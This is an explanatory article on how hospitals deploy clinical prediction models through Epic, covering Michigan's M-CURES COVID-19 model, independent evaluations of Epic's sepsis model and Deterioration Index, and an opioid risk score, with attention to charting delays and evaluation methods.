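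A score on Nebula takes this route:

1. A batch job in Epic starts at a set interval and runs a Reporting Workbench report. The report has a row for each patient or hospital stay and a column for each input, such as age or latest heart rate, and it takes its values directly from Chronicles.
2. Epic sends the table to Nebula, where a function supplied by Epic unpacks it for the hospital's program.
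3. The program prepares the features and computes a score for each row. It can also work out how much each feature contributed.
4. A second Epic function packs the results, and Epic files them in a part of Chronicles reserved for model output.
5. Analysts use the stored score like any other item in the record, for example as a column in a patient list or a condition for an alert.

Values do not pass through the data warehouse, so a value's pipeline delay is the wait for the next run plus the time the run takes. A blood pressure reading waits seven and a half minutes on average if the job runs every 15 minutes, and two hours if it runs every four hours.

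### A COVID-19 model built in a hurry

In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, the leaders of the University of Michigan's hospitals expected more patients than they could easily place. They asked a team of researchers to build a model as fast as possible to help decide who should go home, to a field hospital, to an ordinary ward or to intensive care. The team built the Michigan Critical Care Utilization and Risk Evaluation System (M-CURES).

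The team chose Epic's platform within a week, although they had not used Epic's tools for any of their earlier models. They rejected PMML because it supported so few kinds of model. To save time, they started connecting the model to the health record before they had finished designing the model, and this work changed the design.

Michigan's research warehouse contains almost everything in the record, but in raw form. A model developer can easily retrieve all of a patient's medications and vital signs, but then has to write code to filter and summarise them. In Reporting Workbench, an analyst can add a column for the last set of vital signs, or for whether the patient has had a beta-blocker (a common heart drug), and Epic does the filtering. However, Reporting Workbench offers a narrower choice of data, and somebody has to build and check each column that doesn't exist yet.

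The hospital could spare only a little of one analyst's time, and the work grew in proportion to the number of columns. The team had been trying models with thousands of features, which took almost no extra work when the data came from the warehouse. Once they saw how much work each column took, they limited the model to about ten. They ran experiments on the warehouse data to find the most useful features, and repeatedly asked the analyst which of them a report could include.

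The team's early experiments suggested that going from thousands of features to ten would lower the AUROC by less than 10% in relative terms. That bound still allows a sizable loss. A model whose AUROC fell by the full 10%, from 0.88 to 0.79, would lose nearly a quarter of its advantage over chance (0.5). The team accepted the loss because a model with thousands of features would not have been ready in time for the patients it was meant for. The falls team at Wisconsin made a similar tradeoff when it cut 725 features to 15.

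### The nine variables

*Early identification of patients admitted to hospital for covid-19* (Kamran, Tang and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2022) describes the published version of M-CURES and its evaluation. The researchers began with 2,686 variables and removed those that were often missing, then those that clinicians thought might be linked to the outcome only by accident, along with composite scores that other hospitals might calculate differently. Using 100 COVID-19 admissions that they kept out of the later evaluation, they measured how much accuracy fell when they shuffled one variable's values among patients, and built the final list by adding the most useful variable at each step.

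The nine that remained were:

- age
- respiratory rate
- oxygen saturation
- oxygen flow rate
- the type of pulse oximetry (continuous or intermittent)
- the angle of the head of the bed
- the patient's position during blood pressure measurement
- the acidity of venous blood
- the pressure of carbon dioxide in arterial blood

Several of these variables reflect what the staff did as much as the patient's condition. Nurses probably choose continuous oximetry for patients who worry them, and a patient whose blood pressure they always take lying down may be too ill to sit. Such variables can be informative, but a change in ward routine could alter them even if patients were no more or less ill. The list is also based on few cases of deterioration, about 22 if the 100 admissions resembled Michigan's other COVID-19 admissions.

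The model divides each stay into four-hour windows and turns the nine variables into 88 yes-or-no features per window. Some record the lowest, highest and average value of a measurement in that window, and others record whether anyone took the measurement. The model treats a missing measurement as information rather than filling the gap with an earlier value.

This makes the model sensitive to charting delay. If a nurse counts a patient's breaths at 11:45 and enters the number at 12:20, a live run at 12:00 finds no respiratory rate and sets the "not measured" feature. If the researchers sorted past readings by the time of measurement, as is usual, the same window in the training data would contain the reading. The live model would then lack a value and receive a false signal that nobody had checked the patient. The nine variables also require more than nine simple columns, because a report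 that holds only the latest respiratory rate cannot supply the lowest and the average.

### What the *BMJ* evaluation measured

In early 2020 there were too few COVID-19 patients to train on, so Kamran and colleagues trained the model on earlier patients with a related problem. These were adults admitted through Michigan's emergency department from 2015 to 2019 who needed extra oxygen. The model predicts whether a patient will deteriorate within five days of admission. Deterioration meant dying in hospital or starting on a ventilator, heated high-flow oxygen through the nose, or intravenous drugs to raise blood pressure. The team did not count transfer to intensive care, because hospitals can also give critical care on other wards.

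The Michigan team trained 500 logistic regression models, each on one randomly chosen window per admission, and averaged their predictions. For patients who deteriorated, they trained only on windows that ended at least one full window before the event. If a patient went on a ventilator in the tenth window, for example, they could draw from only the first eight. This kept preparations for treatment out of the training data.

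The team then tested the model at Michigan and 12 other American medical centres on adults with COVID-19 who needed oxygen between March 2020 and February 2021.

| Patients | Admissions | Deteriorated | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, low oxygen, 2015–19 (training) | 35,040 | 3,757 (10.7%) | |
| Michigan, COVID-19 | 956 | 206 (21.6%) | 0.80 |
| 12 other centres, COVID-19 | 8,335 | 1,304 (15.6%) | 0.77 to 0.84 |

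The 95% confidence interval for Michigan's AUROC of 0.80 runs from 0.77 to 0.84. Six of the other centres had fewer than 100 deteriorating patients each, so the team pooled them, and the range in the last row therefore covers seven groups. Across three-month periods, the AUROC varied widely, from 0.73 to 0.83, but did not fall sharply even though treatment changed quickly that year.

The model's probabilities were also accurate at Michigan. The team sorted the predictions into five groups by risk and compared the average prediction in each group with the share of patients who deteriorated. The typical difference was one percentage point, a much closer match than for Michigan's infection model.

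M-CURES might also help hospitals find patients who could safely leave early. For each patient who had not deteriorated after 48 hours, the team averaged the first 11 scores. They set a cut-off so that at least 95% of the patients below it did not deteriorate during the rest of their stay. In the best case, moving those patients to a field hospital or similar facility at 48 hours could have saved up to 7.8 bed-days each. No patient was actually discharged based on a score.

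No hospital sent patient data to Michigan. Each team received the code and a description of the nine variables, found the matching items in its own records, ran the model and returned summary figures. Most of the matching was simple, but some hospitals recorded bed angles below 20° that the model did not recognise, and the teams agreed to count them as 15°. The short list of variables had saved the analyst time at Michigan, and it also saved work here because each extra variable would have required 12 more searches.

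The evaluation was retrospective, and most of the Michigan data came from the research warehouse. The 0.80 therefore corresponds to the infection model's warehouse scores, not its live score. It does not reflect any loss in performance when inputs come through Reporting Workbench every four hours, including any loss from late charting. The external results show that the model works for patients at other hospitals, but they do not measure this loss.

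### Testing on the live path

Hospital developers test a program in Slate before uploading it to Nebula. Slate is a Docker container, a package that contains a program and the exact software it needs, so that it runs the same way on any computer. It copies the Python environment that Epic runs on Azure and adds Epic's functions for unpacking reports and packing results. The Michigan team installed Slate on their own servers, moved their model into it and ran the model on an example report from the analyst. After fixing the errors they found, they used Slate to bundle the code into the file that Epic's cloud accepts, and the analyst linked that file to the report and the batch job.

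The example report was small but useful, because it came from Chronicles through the same steps that would supply the running model. A file like this would have included the shortened medication lists of Michigan's infection model from the start, and anyone who compared it with the warehouse could have noticed the difference.

Such a report covers the patients in the hospital at one moment, so it can reveal a missing column or an unexpected unit, but it has far too few outcomes to measure accuracy. In *Healthcare AI Development Infrastructure*, Ötleş suggests that developers use these reports alongside the large research dataset while building a model, to reduce infrastructure shift. He had not yet tested the idea. The idea seems most promising if a hospital saves a report at every run for months, which would produce the kind of frozen inputs that DEPLOYR stores, with little extra work.

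Models on Epic's platform still train on data from one database and run on data from another. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's guide for its researchers, *Using Nebula for Predictive Model Implementation*, shows this with a model that predicts which patients will leave hospital for a nursing or rehabilitation facility. Adam Wright, who teaches the example, trains a logistic regression on data from Clarity, then builds a Reporting Workbench report in a test copy of Epic to supply the same inputs live. The inputs are age and sex, which hardly differ between the two databases. With medications or vital signs, he would have had to check that the Clarity query and the report column meant the same thing.

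### Shared columns, and who controls them

Once an analyst has built a report column, any other model or report at the hospital can use it, and the IT department maintains it. If an Epic update renames a drug, correcting the column once can fix every model that depends on it. The M-CURES team were used to preparing their own data and at first disliked the narrower choice of data, but they came to see shared columns as better in the long term.

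Vanderbilt has taken this further with a library of 845 features for predictive models, described in *Feature Forward* (Nelson, 2025). The library includes 814 report columns, code to extract and clean the data, and monitoring for drift, meaning changes in a feature's values over time. Building such a library takes a lot of work up front, and by 2025 the centre had used it for two models. Medications (383 features) and diagnoses (270) make up more than three-quarters of it, while vital signs have nine features and other flowsheet entries have 11. A team building a model like M-CURES, which relies mostly on what nurses chart, would still need new columns.

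NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, chose Epic's platform to avoid running servers. In *An Epic cognitive computing platform primer*, Siwicki interviews Yindalon Aphinyanaphongs, who led the work. His team took about seven weeks to install a model that identifies COVID-19 patients likely to do well, and it ran in the background without trouble. He wanted his data scientists to spend their time on models instead of infrastructure, and he considered the detailed specifications for HL7 feeds tedious. The team considers Epic's platform first for every new model and looks elsewhere only if it doesn't suit.

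NYU also shared the model with other Epic hospitals as a complete package that a partner could install in a few hours. Two hospitals had the package at the time of the interview, and both were still looking for clinicians to champion the model or working on its launch. Installing the package does not guarantee that the inputs match. Epic warns developers that hospitals configure the software differently and may chart an item in their own flowsheet row, which someone then has to map. The interview gives no accuracy figures for NYU or its partners, and a satisfied customer in a trade magazine is weak evidence that the platform suits most hospitals. Still, the seven weeks are a useful benchmark, because the falls model at Wisconsin took 15 months from the first talks with operational staff.

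The platform has limits that a hospital cannot program its way around:

- **Timing.** Scores come from a batch job. Stanford's system can run a model when a doctor signs an order, whereas a job that runs every 15 minutes may finish after the decision.
- **Inputs.** Whatever a report column cannot express has to come by another route. Aphinyanaphongs notes that some of NYU's data never enter Epic, so feeds from other vendors need their own connections.
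- **Outputs.** The part of Chronicles that stores scores accepts only certain types of data, such as whole numbers and decimals. A model that produces a paragraph of explanation needs somewhere else to put it.
- **Control.** Analysts decide how the report is built and how often the job runs, and developers usually work outside the IT department. At Michigan, requests could pass through several people before they reached someone who could act on them.

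The last limit is the most likely to cause silent errors. For example, if an analyst changes a column from "latest reading" to "latest reading approved by a nurse", the program still receives a number in the same place and runs as before. Neither Slate nor a successful launch protects against such a change, so the developers need to see the settings and hear about every edit.

### Routes for outside models in 2026

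An outside company, or a hospital without the developer licence, can connect a model in other ways. Epic's developer documentation describes three methods for deploying predictive models and treats CDS Hooks as a separate option for advice. The methods differ in what the hospital must have and when the model runs.

| Route | What the hospital needs | When the model runs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
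| Nebula | Developer Platform licence; an analyst to map the inputs | In batches, often every 15 minutes | Inputs come mainly from report columns |
| PMML | The same licence; an analyst to map the inputs | In batches, often every 15 minutes | Under 4 MB; a few simple kinds of model |
| Outside software that files scores through FHIR | Permission for the software to read and write; a place to show the score | Whenever the outside software has new data | Clinicians may not see what drove the score |
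| CDS Hooks | Analysts to choose the trigger, the conditions and the data to send | When a clinician reaches the chosen step | The answer must come quickly and is meant for display |

In the third route, the vendor's software gathers the inputs, calculates the score on its own computers and writes it back, usually into a flowsheet row. Epic calls this the least helpful option for clinicians, who would find it hard to see which factors produced the score and therefore to trust it. Epic sells the alternative, though, and scores calculated elsewhere can be explained. Corbin and colleagues calculated theirs outside Epic and still let Stanford's doctors hover over a score to see the features that contributed most. This took extra work, which Nebula's standard display would have saved.

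In this route, the age of the data depends on how the software collects them. HL7 messages are the fastest because Epic sends them as events happen. They can be numerous, and hospitals commonly filter them with intermediate software. With FHIR, the delay depends on how often the software requests data. The software can find a ward's current patients in a list that hospital staff maintain.

Files from Epic's reporting tools are slower. Epic says they arrive anywhere from once a day to a couple of times an hour, depending on the tool. Hospital staff write the queries, and the wait for their time varies greatly between hospitals. A vendor can instead license Clarity and write the queries itself, but the data is then also subject to Clarity's delay.

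Bulk FHIR, which exports the records of a whole group of patients at once, is the slowest of these. Epic advises against it for large groups or for data that must be current to the minute. According to SMART Health IT's *Vendor Tips & Tricks*, Epic by default lets a program export the same group only once every 24 hours and recommends no more than 1,000 patients at a time. The hospital can ask to change the interval. Data from a default export would be fresh enough for a weekly list of patients due for screening but too old for M-CURES.

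For live vital signs during surgery, Epic suggests bypassing its database. Many hospitals can split the feed from the monitors before it enters the record, so an outside program receives each reading at the same time as Epic does. The St. Louis team's model for predicting surgery length got its readings about three minutes after they reached the record. Splitting the feed would remove most of that delay, but the program would have to recognise false readings from loose sensors by itself. It would not speed up access to the drug and event entries that anaesthetists type in.

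CDS Hooks suits a model whose prediction informs one decision. Epic's call to the outside service includes a package of FHIR data the hospital's analysts have selected, and the service can request more before it replies. Epic asks vendors to keep the service fast and not to use it for simple notifications, for which an HL7 message is better. In the 2025 slides *Developing and Deploying AI in Healthcare*, McGunigal, who develops cognitive computing software at Epic, presents the company's decision support service to outside AI developers as available. He also says that privacy rules make it hard for developers to capture live patient data and study their model's errors, a problem that affects every outside route. Without the saved inputs to each score, a vendor cannot compare live data with warehouse data, the comparison that exposed Michigan's faults.

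Epic's terms also make outside developers solely responsible for their products, including when a product saves data to the wrong place in a patient's record or slows down the hospital's system.

A simple model may need none of this. Vanderbilt University Medical Center points out that Epic has built-in tools for rules and point scores, and that a model with few features can often be rewritten for them. The formula for a logistic regression is:

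log-odds of the outcome = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

If every input *x* is 1 or 0, dividing the weights by a common unit and rounding them turns the model into a score sheet. For example, if invented weights of 0.7 for being over 75, 1.4 for an earlier fall and 0.6 for dementia are divided by 0.7 and rounded, they become one, two and one points. Rounding slightly reduces accuracy. M-CURES could not be converted exactly because it averages the probabilities of 500 regressions, but the 15-feature falls model in Madison is close to a score sheet. Epic can calculate point scores in real time as well as in batches, so a rounded model could give the doctor a score based on the reading just typed in, while a more accurate model on Nebula would not include that reading until its next run.

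## Epic's built-in models for sepsis and deterioration and its software for checking them

A hospital that uses a ready-made Epic model avoids much of the work that Michigan and Stanford did. The model runs inside the EHR and reads the live record, so the hospital doesn't have to build a second data path, and the next run starts at most 15 or 20 minutes after a new value is recorded.

The hospital's analysts have to map each input to the local record, and someone has to choose the score that triggers an alert. The model can use only what staff have entered by the time it runs. Epic developed its first sepsis model on records from three health organisations, so the training data did not include the patients or charting habits of the other customers that ran it.

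### Michigan's first test of the sepsis model

Sepsis is organ damage that occurs when the body's response to an infection gets out of control. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Antibiotics and fluids work best when given early, but the early signs, such as a fast heart rate, have many other causes.

Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, is a logistic regression that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. Its 50 inputs include laboratory results, vital signs, earlier hospital stays and medication orders, according to Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. Epic suggested that hospitals set the alert threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan chose 6.

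In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan published what they described as the first independent test of Epic's sepsis model. It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the alert threshold Michigan used, the model identified 33% of the sepsis cases and raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Sepsis occurred in 12% of the stays with an alert, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

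Part of the gap comes from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh thought Epic's definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

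Epic replied that Michigan's threshold was low, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals have to tune the model before using it. The company also denied that the model was secret, saying that its customers' administrators can see the formula and the inputs. The threshold does not explain the AUROC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of cases and would have missed more.

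*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) also quotes Epic as saying that the model would probably have caught 183 sepsis patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. These patients had not received antibiotics in time, so an alert could have helped them. But the model issued alerts on about 38 hospital stays for each such patient.

### Scores that follow the doctor's order

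Doctors often start treating sepsis before the patient meets any formal definition of it. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how accurate Epic's scores were before treatment began. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis stays, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps show how severe sepsis is) before the patient met the formal definition.

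The team gave each stay its highest score, then repeated the calculation with earlier and earlier cut-offs.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

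An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than chance. An invented case shows how the model could score so much better in the upper rows. At 14:00 a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and an antibiotic. The model runs at 14:15, and the new antibiotic order raises the score from 4 to 7, past the threshold. At 14:55 a laboratory result shows that the patient's kidneys are failing, so the patient now meets the criteria. If a study counts every score before 14:55, this one counts as a warning 40 minutes early, although the doctor has suspected sepsis since 14:00. The case uses the median time between antibiotic order and criteria that Kamran and colleagues found, which was 55 minutes.

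The problem is data provenance, not a temporal leak. The antibiotic order was in Chronicles at 14:15, so a researcher who rebuilt the record as it stood at that moment would compute the same score. A silent trial would confirm the model's accuracy, and a comparison of live and warehouse data would find nothing wrong. But unlike a temperature, which describes the patient's body, an antibiotic order records what a clinician already suspects, so a score that depends on it can simply reflect that suspicion back to staff. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) calls this a mismatch between when the model gets the information and when clinicians most need it.

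Epic's training method probably strengthened the effect. If sepsis onset is defined as the moment a clinician intervenes, a model does well by recognising the orders placed around that moment. In Michigan's data, the AUROC fell furthest, to 0.53, when the team stopped counting predictions at the first blood culture order, which doctors tend to place when their suspicion is strong. Stopping at the first order for fluids barely changed it, leaving it at 0.61.

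Part of the drop occurs because early scores rest on less information. Sepsis patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 when they met the criteria. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47. By that comparison, the difference of 0.06 is a better estimate than the full 0.15 of how much the Epic model's performance depended on clinicians' suspicions.

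Taking each stay's highest score also lowers any model's measured performance here. With a score every 20 minutes, a patient who met the criteria after the median five hours had about 15 scores. A patient without sepsis who stayed for the median 86 hours had about 258, so there were many more chances of a high one. This affects both models, so the difference between them is more informative than either figure alone.

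In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, an Epic spokesperson said that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had published on its benefits for patients. The published results are mixed. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a study in which patients whose doctors received the alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital. Burgin and colleagues, cited by Kamran and colleagues, found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. Cull and colleagues reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced the alert. But Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that Cull's team identified cases from billing codes, and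 that greater awareness may have led staff to diagnose milder cases.

An alert can speed up treatment even if it adds no new information. In nearly half of Michigan's sepsis stays, the first of the four orders was a lactate test. A doctor waiting for the result may order the antibiotic sooner when an alert appears. In that case the model works as a reminder, and a simple rule triggered by the lactate order might have the same effect.

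### The revised model

Epic started work on a new sepsis model in February 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, and released it in 2022. The new version uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis when clinicians suspect an infection, as shown by a culture and antibiotics, and a standard measure of organ function worsens by at least two points. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports, based on internal documents, that Epic began advising hospitals to train the model on their own records before use and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders.

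The inputs still include clinicians' actions. Dutta and colleagues list medication administrations, procedures and nursing assessments. A nurse gives a dose after a doctor has ordered it, so the administration is a later sign of the same suspicion that led to the order.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the revised version on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four health systems, each of which had trained it locally. They set the threshold at each system to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

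| Health system | AUROC before sepsis | AUROC before the first clinician order | Threshold that catches 60% | Flagged patients with sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

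The original model ran silently alongside the revised one and had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84. The revised model did better everywhere, and its performance fell only slightly when the team excluded scores from after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Among the patients it identified, the alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order.

Alert thresholds do not transfer between hospitals, even for the same model and the same definition of sepsis. A score of 20 would set off an alert at Michigan but not at the other three systems. Michigan and Oregon are specialist referral centres, where patients are sicker and more sepsis starts after admission. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan, and cases that begin there seem easier to predict. The original model's performance also varied between hospitals. It was worse in those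 with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* that testing a model at other hospitals cannot establish whether it will work at the next one. They recommend testing it locally before launch and regularly afterward, since unchanged systems can lose calibration, as Kopanitsa found.

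The last column of the table reflects the timing of one input, the complete blood count. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour of a visit unless the patient has a result from this test. The researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a result, which removed 30% of Michigan's cases. If those patients count as missed, a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 42% of all cases. The shortfall depends on how quickly each hospital draws blood and runs the test, which neither retraining the model nor a faster pipeline would change.

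The new definition also leaves the outcome dependent on clinicians' judgement. A patient whom nobody suspects of infection gets no culture or antibiotics and so cannot count as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their test therefore excludes untreated sepsis, where an independent warning would help most. Alerts could also have added cases by prompting cultures and antibiotics, but a large effect is unlikely because the sepsis rate stayed close to its earlier level at all four systems.

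### A silent test at Mass General Brigham

Dutta and colleagues ran the revised model silently, to avoid the influence of alerts, at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern United States, from March to August 2024. They matched each input to its local equivalent and trained the model on about 250,000 visits from early 2023. On 198,494 later visits, the AUROC was 0.89 with the Sepsis-3 definition, 0.94 with the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals, and 0.85 with the CDC's.

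The AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when the team discarded scores from after the first blood culture or antibiotic order. This was almost certain to happen because the team dated the onset of Sepsis-3 to the culture or antibiotic, so the main calculation already excluded nearly all of those scores. Lactate orders are a better test because they are not part of the definition. The AUROC was 0.75 when the team used only scores from before the first lactate order.

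Lost clues may not explain all of that drop. The area under the precision-recall curve, which tends to rise when the outcome is more common, went up from 0.24 to 0.38, so the patients left in the comparison probably had a higher rate of sepsis, and a group of sicker patients is harder to rank. The revised model clearly depends less on clinicians' suspicions than the original, but Dutta and colleagues go too far in reporting no significant loss before clinicians recognised sepsis.

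The overall AUROC of 0.89 is also high largely because many of the visits were easy to classify. About 68% were by people who went home from the emergency department, and few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75.

One mapping decision shows how charting delays can cause errors in a vendor model. When the record had no entry for oxygen delivery, the team had the model treat the patient as breathing room air. This is usually right, but a nurse may have put a mask on the patient and not yet charted it. Until the entry is made, the model treats the patient as not needing oxygen.

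### One score per stay or every score

Most of these AUROCs use one score for each patient, usually the highest, but staff receive alerts throughout the stay and have to decide each time whether to go to the bedside. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared evaluation per patient with evaluation per prediction at three hospitals near Boston. The revised model ran silently there for 31,951 stays between August and October 2024, of which 1,049 (3.3%) involved sepsis. The hospitals used Epic's general version, without local training, and Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25.

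For the usual evaluation, the team took each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and every other patient's highest score from the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. For the other evaluation, they took each patient's highest score in the past two hours, at each hour of the stay, and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight hours. The AUROC averaged over the hours was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

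Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method overstates the model's performance because it uses the time of sepsis onset to choose which scores count. A nurse looking at an alert doesn't know whether sepsis is eight hours away. The method also leaves out false alarms from earlier in a sepsis patient's stay.

Wong and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 when they used every score to predict sepsis within 12 hours, well above the 0.62 near Boston. Local training and the averaging by hour may each explain some of the difference. Sepsis mostly starts early, and in the Boston data 72% of cases began within 12 hours. If scores are also higher early in a stay, that pattern raises the AUROC when all hours are pooled, but not when patients are compared at the same hour. Even in the Wong study, staff would have had to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that would begin within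 12 hours.

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for several hours to reduce the burden, and Wong and colleagues recommend doing so. In the Boston data, muting a patient's alerts for eight hours lowered the AUROC to 0.53. A false alarm in the morning can mute a correct alert that afternoon. To reduce interruptions, a hospital could mute the message and still show the current score in the patient list.

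### The Deterioration Index and the teams that answered it

Epic's Deterioration Index covers a broader range of outcomes than the sepsis model. Epic trained it to predict death, resuscitation or transfer to intensive care, and the software recalculates it every 15 minutes. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* notes that Epic had not published the model's structure or training procedure. United States disclosure rules now address this kind of gap.

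RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, began validating the index at its main teaching hospital in February 2023. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, the hospital first checked how often alerts fired and for whom, and then made them less sensitive. It set the red alert at a score of 60 and chose to send it to the rapid response team, critical care staff who go to patients in trouble on other wards, instead of to the patient's own doctor or nurse. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports that the model used 31 inputs and that the alert went directly to the team's mobile devices. The group then extended the system to its ten other hospitals.

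*NEJM AI* published the study of the rollout in 2026. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes its comparison of 23,132 high-risk patients from before and after the change. The share who died in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the odds of death were 18% lower after adjustment for differences in risk. Rapid response teams attended 37.5% of the high-risk stays, up from 25.3%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

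Press accounts reported the 18% fall in odds as a fall in mortality, but when an outcome is this common, a percentage change in odds is larger than the matching change in risk. A risk of 23.1% is equivalent to odds of 0.231/0.769 = 0.300. Reducing those odds by 18% gives 0.246, or a risk of 19.8%. The adjusted fall is therefore about 3.3 percentage points, or 14% of the original risk. The unadjusted odds fell by 24%, so some of the unadjusted improvement came from patients who were at lower risk to begin with.

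The extra team visits alone are very unlikely to explain the whole adjusted fall in mortality of 3.3 percentage points. Teams attended an additional 12.2% of high-risk stays, so they would have had to prevent a death in more than one in four of those stays, in a group where fewer than one in four patients died. Teams may also have arrived earlier for patients they would have seen anyway, which the attendance figures don't measure. Staff training, greater attention to deteriorating patients and general improvements in care over those years probably all contributed.

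Using the score to define the group creates another problem. The study counted patients who reached the highest-risk category. If nurses charted more often or more fully once they knew that a score depended on it, more patients with milder illness might have crossed 60, which would have lowered the group's death rate even if no lives were saved. Risk adjustment removes this effect only to the extent that it measures how ill the patients were.

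This design does not isolate the model's effect. Every hospital received the alerts, the training and the direct line to the rapid response team together, and none sent the same alerts from a simpler score such as the National Early Warning Score, whose formula is public. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". The results support adopting the whole programme but provide little evidence on whether Epic's index was the best score to use in it.

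Researchers can make a sharper comparison because alerts depend on a threshold. Patients who score 59 and 61 are nearly alike, but only those who score 61 trigger a red alert, so a sudden difference in outcomes at 60 would point to the alert rather than to changes over time. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* reports a study that used this method, called regression discontinuity, on four wards at Stanford's hospital in 2021 and 2022. There too, the alert came with an agreed routine for nurses and doctors, so the method measures their combined effect.

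### An opioid score that flags almost nobody

Epic also sells a model that estimates a patient's risk of opioid abuse or overdose. Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026) tested it on 704,764 adults with no diagnosis of opioid use disorder who visited primary care clinics in three health systems between April 2021 and December 2022. The outcome was a diagnosis of opioid use disorder or an overdose in the 12 months after the patient's first score.

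The c-statistic (AUROC) was 0.815, but the sensitivity was only 0.078, as the high-risk category included 185 of the 2,362 patients who went on to have the outcome. Sensitivity can be this low with an AUROC of 0.815 because sensitivity, unlike the AUROC, depends on the cut-off, which here put 99.6% of patients in the low-risk group.

Of the 0.4% above it, about 2,665 people, about 6.9% had the outcome, compared with 0.3% of all patients. A clinic with room for a few extra assessments could reasonably start with them, but it would be a mistake to treat everyone else as safe, since 2,177 of the cases came from that group. A lower cut-off would catch more cases but cause more false alarms. The model also underestimated the risk of the patients who had the outcome, so a doctor who took its percentages at face value would be misled.

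The outcome again depends on what clinicians diagnose. If the model rates a patient as low risk, and the patient has undiagnosed opioid use disorder but does not overdose, the prediction counts as correct. Clinics that ask about opioids more often would record more cases, which could change the measured accuracy of the same scores.

### Seismometer

In 2024 Epic released seismometer, its first open-source software, as a free download to make local tests like these easier. Epic describes it as "AI model evaluation with a focus on healthcare". The code comes mostly as notebooks, documents that combine programs with the charts they produce.

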